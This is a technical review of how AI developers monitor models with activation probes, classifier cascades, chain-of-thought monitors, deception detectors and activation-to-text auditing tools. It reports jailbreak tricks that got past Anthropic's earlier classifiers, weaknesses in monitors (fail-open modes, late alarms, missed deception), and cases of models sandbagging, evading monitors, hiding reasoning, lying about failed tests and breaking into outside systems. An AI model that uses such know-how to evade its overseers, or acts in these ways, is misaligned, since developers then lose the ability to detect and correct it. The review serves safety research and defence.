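Anthropic's cascade has a single escalation threshold and sends every case above it to the second classifier, whereas the other design lets the probe decide high-scoring cases alone. Both let through attacks that get a low score from the probe. Letting the probe decide high-scoring cases saves some calls to the larger model, but it leaves the probe's most confident false alarms uncorrected. The saving is also small when attacks are rare, because few requests get high scores. If an alarm blocks a user, checking every flagged case is usually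 better, although the second model may wrongly release an attack that the probe had caught.

The Gemini team first tried thresholds at equal distances above and below the probe's normal threshold, then let the two vary separately and compared the possible pairs on the validation data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, a cascade that called Flash about 8% of the time had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the error rise again, which suggests that when the probe was most confident, it was more reliable than Flash. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

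The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The team also plotted the curves from test results, so their lowest points may be slightly optimistic. The evidence that a cascade can match a large model at a small fraction of the cost is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. The 8% figure could also change in deployment, where attacks and look-alikes make up far less of the traffic than in the tests.

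### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system is designed to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one text classifier for prompts and another for replies. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around it. Attackers could split a harmful question into fragments, for example by scattering them through a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble them. They could also tell the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the reply looked harmless when the classifier checked it without the prompt.

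The team responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This was harder to evade but cost about 50% more to run. Putting a smaller text classifier in front of it reduced the cost, since only about 10% of traffic then reached the larger one. But the small classifier still had to read everything, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. The final version replaced it with a linear probe and works as follows:

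1. The probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects, and scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier and uses the result to decide whether to refuse.

Step 3 uses the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. If the probe gave 2 and the classifier −3, the combined score would be 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. A negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score, but it has to be more negative to outweigh a very high one.

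Including the probe's score in the final decision helps because the probe and the text classifier make somewhat different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model, the scores of an earlier probe and a text classifier were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining that probe with the text classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The team chose the weighting that worked best on those same exchanges, which somewhat overstates the benefit, although equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, so it would have been a poor choice for refusing requests on its own.

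Scoring a reply as it appears creates a training problem. The label applies to the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may have a harmless opening. If half the exchanges that begin in a certain way turn out to be harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that opening. Anthropic's team averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weighted the penalty at each position t by

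wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, the last receives about 99% of the weight. The probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any high score, which is appropriate because one alarm can cut off the rest of the reply.

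The table compares the four versions, with cost shown relative to the earlier system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
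| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system's refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, which scored a month of real traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Most of the remaining alarms could still be false. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of the million requests were attacks, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

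Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, which is a single attack that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. The low count is only weak evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break, because the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two vulnerabilities at the two-text cascade's discovery rate. Paid testers had also found no universal jailbreak in that cascade, but experts outside the testing programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The compute saving is much clearer, as adding the probe cut the cascade's compute use about eightfold.

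### Probes at Google and OpenAI

Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the design of the probes Google runs in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from the team's test sets, not from that deployment. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

OpenAI introduced probes, which it calls activation classifiers, in two of the models it released in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's safeguards against cyber misuse blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The company acknowledged that the extra blocking would inconvenience some legitimate users, and it let them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

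OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the classifiers work on a later model. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The system then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. If the second check clears a false alarm, the user gets the reply after a short delay. OpenAI uses this arrangement for higher-risk cases.

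All conversations also go through a two-stage cascade. The first stage, which includes activation classifiers, only checks whether the conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags the topic, a language model trained on OpenAI's safety policy judges whether the reply is dangerous. Filtering by topic gives attackers fewer chances to disguise a harmful request as a harmless one on the same subject, but it sends a lot of legitimate biology and security work to the more expensive language model.

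OpenAI uses similar methods to monitor its own models during training and testing. It expanded this monitoring after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token the model generates. They pass possible problems to a series of increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

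OpenAI estimates that the whole monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Probes use little computing power, but a monitoring system built around them can still use a lot if the later stages do a lot of processing.

### Blocking, logging and late alarms

A probe can run inline, where it is able to stop a reply, or asynchronously, where it examines activations without making the model wait. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source library that supports both. The extra time per token for an inline probe is approximately

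m × (time to copy an activation + time to score it),

where m is the number of activations the probe reads per token. If copying and scoring take half a millisecond and the probe reads one layer, a 1,000-token reply takes half a second longer.

An asynchronous probe receives activations through a queue. If the queue fills up, the operator can discard the oldest activations, discard the newest, or slow the model down. Discarding activations keeps the service fast but may remove the tokens that contain the evidence. Asynchronous monitoring is suitable for research and for spotting repeated misuse by an account, but less suitable when a single reply or action could do serious damage. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra, which reads the model's reasoning and actions, runs asynchronously, and OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

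Operators also need to decide what happens if an inline probe crashes or takes too long. The system can fail open, which lets the reply continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than an interrupted reply. By default, after five failures in a row, the library switches the probe to a mode with no time limit and logs a warning. Operators who rely on the time limit need to watch for that warning.

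Even a fast inline probe may not stop the model immediately. Programs that serve language models to many users, such as the widely used vLLM, process tokens from many requests in one batch. vLLM schedules a whole step before checking whether any request has been cancelled, so the model produces at least one more token after the alarm, and perhaps a few more under heavy load. Making vLLM wait for one slow probe delays every other request in the batch.

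Batching can also cause silent errors. The activations for all requests arrive in a single table whose rows can belong to different users at each step, so the software must match rows to users again each time. A mistake could stop the wrong person's reply. In some models, vLLM also holds the MLP's output separately from the running total that a probe normally reads. If the software copied only the MLP's output, the probe would receive numbers unlike those it was trained on, probably without any visible failure.

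### Who reviews the alarms

Human review is feasible only if the automated stages remove most of the false alarms. If a reviewer needs five minutes per case, the 7,090 alarms from the probe in the first example would take about 590 hours. The 437 that remain after the more effective second check would take about 36 hours.

OpenAI's internal monitoring sends alerts about likely breaches of a critical security boundary to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is practical for a company's own training runs, where a mistaken pause mainly wastes time.

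Public services involve more people in the decision, sometimes including the user. For misuse of Astra, OpenAI looks at patterns across an account, starting with automated review and adding manual review in some cases. It may then add monitoring, tighten restrictions or ban the account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue, but tasks run through the programming interface stop. Asking the user makes sense if the agent may have exceeded its instructions, but it would be useless against misuse because the user is the suspected attacker.

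Reviewing alarms reveals false positives but not missed attacks. In the example, the probe misses about nine attacks among about 993,000 unflagged requests, so a reviewer sampling these at random would read more than 100,000 on average before finding one. OpenAI had the same problem with a monitor of its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that, without more targeted tests, the company could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misbehaviour in open-ended real use. Operators therefore have to estimate the false negative rate largely from attacks that they or hired testers create, which may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

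### When the monitored model changes

A text classifier can often protect a new model without retraining because its input is only text. A probe uses a model's internal activations, whose meaning depends on the particular model, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

To replace a probe, developers use the new model's activations to choose a layer and train again. They also need to set the threshold again, since a score of 2 from the new probe may not mean the same as a 2 from the old one. If the system combines the probe's score with a text classifier's, as Anthropic's does, they also need to check how much weight each score gets. They can reuse most of the labelled prompts, but examples that include replies may need updating if the new model writes differently or is vulnerable to different attacks.

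## Detecting deception that the model does not state

Developers can usually label misuse by reading the transcript, because a request for malware is harmful however the model interprets it. Deception is harder to label. If a coding agent reports that a program passed its tests when some had failed, the transcript shows that the report was false, but not whether the agent misread the results or hid them.

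*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Labelling a reply as a lie therefore requires a claim about what the model believes, and labelling it as strategic deception also requires a claim about its goals. Smith and colleagues count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour, and one reply is rarely enough to establish that.

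### Why labels for deception are often wrong

Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex than a plan. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without considering what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent might believe. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained by reward (reinforcement learning) to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which avoided the monitor's penalty. It may have planned this, or it may only have picked up the habit. The same doubt applies to models that misbehave in response to a planted trigger.

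Another problem is that a model may say something false because it is playing a role, without meaning to deceive anyone. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression. MASK would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was deceiving anyone. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

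A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, but Gemini almost always abandoned a MASK character when they told it to stop role-playing. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere. A researcher who compared the claim with Gemini's usual answer would still have labelled it a lie.

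These problems affect many labels. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models neutral questions to establish their beliefs, then repeated the questions under pressure. When a second model reviewed the apparent lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed.

A model's chain of thought sometimes shows that it is being deceptive, for example when it writes that it intends to hide failed tests. But researchers who rely only on the chain of thought for labels will label all unstated deception as honest, so they can't tell whether a detector would catch it.

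### The decline of written reasoning as evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. In early work, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was substantially more effective than watching only its actions and final answers in almost every setting it studied. Reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make the reasoning much harder to monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

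Six months later, OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The overview gives no percentages. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol.

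Most of OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. Overall, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text. A drop in incriminating text could mean that the model does more of its reasoning internally, or that it leaves out steps it could have written down. In either case, monitors that read the written reasoning would be less useful.

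Anthropic reported similar behaviour in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to a commentary by akulakov, the card describes a case in which the model reasoned about deception internally and carried it out, but left no trace of this in its written reasoning. Anthropic also used tools that turn activations into text, and in about 29% of test sessions their output suggested that the model had recognised the test without saying so. This figure measures unstated awareness of testing, not the rate of deception.

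The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, expects oversight to weaken further unless developers intervene. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts on the institute's behalf and identified more than twenty ways this could happen. Future models might reason in internal states instead of text, store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights between sessions. They might also recognise audits more often and behave differently during them. Monitoring a model's actions would still catch obviously harmful ones, but it is not enough on its own. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the properties oversight depends on.

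Experts disagree about whether models that reason internally will replace today's models. Taylor and colleagues consider white-box methods a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

### Building a deception probe

Much of the later work builds on or tests a procedure from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). As Cooney and colleagues describe and reimplement it, the procedure has five steps:

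1. **Write contrasting examples.** A prompt tells the model either to be honest or to deceive. A short factual statement follows, with its last five words removed.
2. **Train the probe.** Researchers save the activations from the last five tokens of each shortened statement at one layer, and fit a linear probe to separate the two kinds of prompt.
3. **Score new replies.** A reply's score is the mean over its visible tokens.
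4. **Set the threshold on ordinary traffic.** Researchers score replies to everyday requests from a public collection called Alpaca, and choose a threshold that flags 1% of them.
5. **Test the probe where nobody told the model to lie.** In one such test, a model plays a trading assistant that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

The last step matters because a probe can do well in training by detecting the instruction to deceive, which will be absent in real use. But the trading test gives the model an elaborate character to play, so Smith and colleagues question whether a false answer to the manager is real deception.

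The choice of prompts in the first step has a large effect on how well a probe performs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the instruction that sets up the model's behaviour. The training data, the layer and the method of combining token scores had far less effect.

According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and a probe that detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code took the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of the 99th percentile of the replies' average scores.

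Pooling token scores gives long replies more influence on the threshold. Suppose 95 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other five have 10 tokens each, all scoring 2. Only 50 of the 19,050 tokens score 2, so the 99th percentile is 0. A threshold just above 0 would flag five replies in 100 instead of the intended one. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, detection on a role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

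*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. Its probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive records with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that flagged 1%.

The agents in that test ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the records. The probe therefore detected what GLM-4.7-Flash could infer from the text. That could help an auditor, but it isn't evidence of what Gemini represented or believed when it acted.

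### Lies that come from training

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on instructed deception, but safety researchers worry most about the lies a model might tell if it acquired a hidden goal during training. *Liars' Bench* by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) covers both prompted and trained lying. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors tested on it performed near chance in many settings.

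Some of its settings don't instruct the model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes two of these. One records whether a model denies knowing the answer when the user states a harmful purpose. Another records whether it chooses a different multiple-choice answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.

Poor results on these tests may partly reflect bad labels. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, a model that contradicts it may be telling the truth. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety training check the recorded answers in the multiple-choice setting. For replies from Llama-3.3-70B, it disagreed with the recorded answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model can make mistakes too, but the researchers' spot checks of the source questions found a similarly high error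 rate.

It is also unclear whether models trained to keep a secret are actually lying. For example, a model trained to deny knowing the user's gender is lying only if it has a belief about it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

They then trained 13 organisms of their own, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion weights. They trained some to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They trained others to do badly at maths on purpose, but only in English. The team kept only replies whose written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief, and tested two kinds of organism on unfamiliar tasks. One task was to translate into French a sentence about going to a bakery, in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender.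 Organisms based on the older Qwen model used the intended gender in 60% of such cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%.

The team compared these organisms with models that had only been prompted to lie about trivia questions. They tested three detectors that don't read the chain of thought. The Goldowsky-Dill probe reads the reply. The *Did-You-Lie* probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions instead of its activations. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

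| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

To find out why, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret through a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still scored about 0.5, so it failed to detect this kind of lie whether the lie came from prompting or training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning had weakened its signal.

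A language model that read the chain of thought did better than any of these detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the team had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave this method an advantage. The result doesn't show how well it would work on a model that does not write out its reasoning, which is when a probe would be most useful.

In the prompted tests, which covered 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. Nobody yet knows whether this also holds for lies that models have been trained to tell.

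### Probes that learn the wrong thing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers one explanation for why a probe can fail on a model that learned to deceive. If all of the probe's training examples come from a cooperating model, the true answer always matches the answer the model is about to give, so the probe can learn to track either one. A probe that tracks the model's upcoming answer will be wrong whenever the model lies.

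In experiments designed to separate the two, probes trained only on cooperative examples had AUROCs near zero at the model's last layer, so they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on a mixture of cooperative and deceptive examples reached 1.0, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely, which shows that the information about the truth was still present in the model. But the task was artificial, and the researchers knew which answers were lies, so they could include some in the training data.

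Training on more varied data may not make a detector work on every kind of deception. Hopkins and colleagues trained whole language models, rather than probes, to decide whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors transferred best between similar settings. A detector trained on models denying a particular ability also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help detect deception in role-play.

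Developers could instead use different probes for different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit, because the researchers matched probes to kinds of deception after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers can get some of this gain by choosing probes in advance if they know which kind of deception they are looking for.

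### A role-player, a mistake and an omission

Suppose a coding agent runs 40 tests on a program, three fail, and a user asks how the tests went. The table shows three situations in which the user could get a misleading answer.

| Situation | Reply | Does the model represent the reply as false? | Is it trying to mislead the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has asked it to play a dishonest contractor | "All 40 tests passed." | Probably | No |
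| It has misread the results | "All 40 tests passed." | No | No |
| It wants to hide the failures | "The login tests all passed." | No, because this is true | Yes |

A probe might give the role-player a high score because it responds to the instruction to be dishonest, the style of fiction, the falsehood of the line, or the character's intention to mislead. A researcher could narrow this down by having the same character answer a question truthfully. If the score stays high, the probe is responding to the role or the instruction rather than to the false statement.

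The **mistaken model** should get a low score from a probe that detects lying. A high score might mean that the probe responds to uncertainty or to the failed tests mentioned in the log. It might also mean that an earlier layer represented the results correctly and the model lost the information later, which is neither a clear lie nor an ordinary mistake. Even if the probe correctly scores the model low, the user still has a false report, and rerunning the tests would be a better check.

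Models' reports about themselves can also be mistaken. Hopkins and colleagues describe models that choose an answer because a star marks it, then give a different reason. The computation that produces the explanation may have no access to the real cause. Cooney and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have on 17.5–20% of their questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. A detector that relies on a model's account of itself will be subject to such errors.

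A probe that detects false statements would probably miss the **omission**, because the reply contains none. A probe could detect it only by responding to something else, such as an intention to mislead or the model's attention to the failures. To test this, a researcher could compare the reply with the same words from an agent whose tests had all passed. If the two get similar scores, the probe doesn't detect the omission. In *AgentDecept*, adding concealment and equivocation to the original target, falsification, lowered the detection rate from 56.8% to 35.9% at the same 2% false positive rate.

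### Setting a threshold for an unfamiliar model

In the trained organisms, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. It often ranked lies above honest replies, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each organism and set the threshold on that organism's replies to everyday requests, whereas the test questions asked about the model's own behaviour.

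For example, suppose a probe flags replies that score above 2, and this threshold flags 1% of replies to everyday requests. When an auditor asks the model about itself, its honest replies score around −1 and its lies around 1. The probe ranks nearly every lie above nearly every honest reply, but it flags none of the lies because they score below 2.

The auditor could set a new threshold using similar questions that the model is known to answer honestly. Cooney and colleagues wrote such control questions. For example, they asked a model organism that hid its belief about the user's gender whether it knew the user's age. But an auditor examining an unfamiliar model may not know which topics it is honest about. The threshold also depends on very few cases. If the auditor uses 1,000 ordinary replies and allows 1% false positives, the ten highest scores determine the threshold.

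Comparing models is harder still. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post, points out that an auditor needs to know what scores harmless models get before calling one model's scores suspiciously high. Those scores may vary with each model's training and with the length, style and language of its replies. On prompted lies, the balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe also varied by model, from 0.64 for a small Qwen model to 0.95 for several larger models.

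### The shortage of natural examples

Researchers could avoid some of these problems if they had many examples of real deception to study. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses a partial substitute: Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. Qwen models often make false claims when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

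The researchers generated 960 questions and selected the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, keeping 90 for the final test. They then compared ways of detecting false answers. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements worked about as well as asking the censored model to judge its own answers, which came close to the performance of an uncensored model. The probes' advantage was that they needed less compute.

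These lies are more natural than those of a model organism, but an occasional correct answer doesn't prove that the model represents its usual answer as false while giving it, because the censorship could be a reflex. Agents may eventually provide better examples, because their actions can contradict what they say. If an agent deletes a file of failed tests and then reports that no tests failed, that is stronger evidence of deception than any answer in a chat. Smith and colleagues caution that behaviour outside the laboratory also has more possible explanations.

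To show that an artificial test contains a lie, its designers must first establish what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues note that this restricts such tests to lies that some method can already detect. A model under pressure to avoid detection may also change its internal signals. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* describes how training with a lie detector can lead to either honesty or evasion.

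Cooney and colleagues think current detectors could still help to direct an investigation, where a moderate signal is useful even if it reflects general misbehaviour instead of lying. But they think the detectors are far from being able to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". For GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models they tested, the best detector that didn't read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, and that was only on prompted lies.

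## Auditing a model before release and after an incident

Auditors can use evidence that would be too weak to trigger an alarm, because they have time to check it. Before a release, they look for unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests have missed. After an incident, they try to find out why the model acted as it did. An audit that uses a model's internals has four steps:

1. **Notice odd behaviour.** Language models now do much of the searching. In Petri, a tool from Anthropic, one model invents scenarios for another, plays the user and makes up the results of any software the other model runs.
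2. **Form a hypothesis** about the cause by reading the transcript and examining the model's activations.
3. **Test the hypothesis.** The auditor can change the prompt or the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, or search the training data for examples that could have taught it.
4. **Fix the cause and retest.**

Sparse autoencoders can help with the second step, but the auditor then has to interpret a list of features, whereas a newer tool produces ordinary text.

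### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor reconstructs the activation from that explanation alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the explanation must contain much of the information in the activation.

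Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers save an activation h from one layer, rescaled to a length of 1.
2. The verbaliser receives a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace the numbers that the verbaliser would normally look up for it with a scaled-up copy of h.
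3. The verbaliser writes an explanation z, usually four or five short passages.
4. The reconstructor reads z and outputs its estimate of the activation, AR(z).
5. An optimiser adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser, with higher rewards for explanations that led to smaller errors.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared error:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

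Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

The FVE is 0 for guessing the mean and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For example, if guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they left 20–40% of the variation unexplained.

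Nothing in the loss rewards text that is readable or true, and the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a model would need to keep track of at a given point in a text. This stage alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. In the final NLAs, paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their passages or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

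An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would take about 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which tokens to examine. NLAs need far too much compute for the continuous monitoring that probes can do.

A related tool, the **activation oracle**, is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as whether it represents the model's situation as a test. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer, for example because an instruction in the prompt determined it.

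An oracle lets the auditor ask about a specific property, but the question can suggest the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their NLAs into oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no question, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence that the model is thinking about Russian than an oracle's "yes" to a direct question.

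### False claims in the explanations

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For example, the explanation for a text about Korean historical records included the false statement that the text mentioned a chronicle called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. An auditor can catch this kind of mistake by checking the text, but a false statement about what the model was planning is much harder to catch. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may also infer things from an activation that the original model never inferred.

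Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the explanations' claims about the input text. General themes were right more often than specific details, and most of the false claims were related to the topic. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared for several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not lower it.

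The researchers' rule is to trust themes that recur across tokens and to look for other evidence before believing a single detail. But repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbaliser interprets them all, so it can repeat the same mistake.

### Two cases from the Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In one conversation that drew a Russian reply, the user had mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the model began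 to write in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

The model seemed to keep treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had been left in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to detect faint signs of a user's "real" language. The team later found such examples in the training data. It would be stronger evidence still if the model stopped switching languages after being retrained on corrected data.

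In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) question how much the NLA contributed. They gave two older Claude models a description of the language switching, without the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 included the faulty data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. They got similar results for the other three case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to suggest a cause. An auditor could therefore have thought of the right hypothesis without an NLA, though the NLA may have shown which hypothesis to pursue first.

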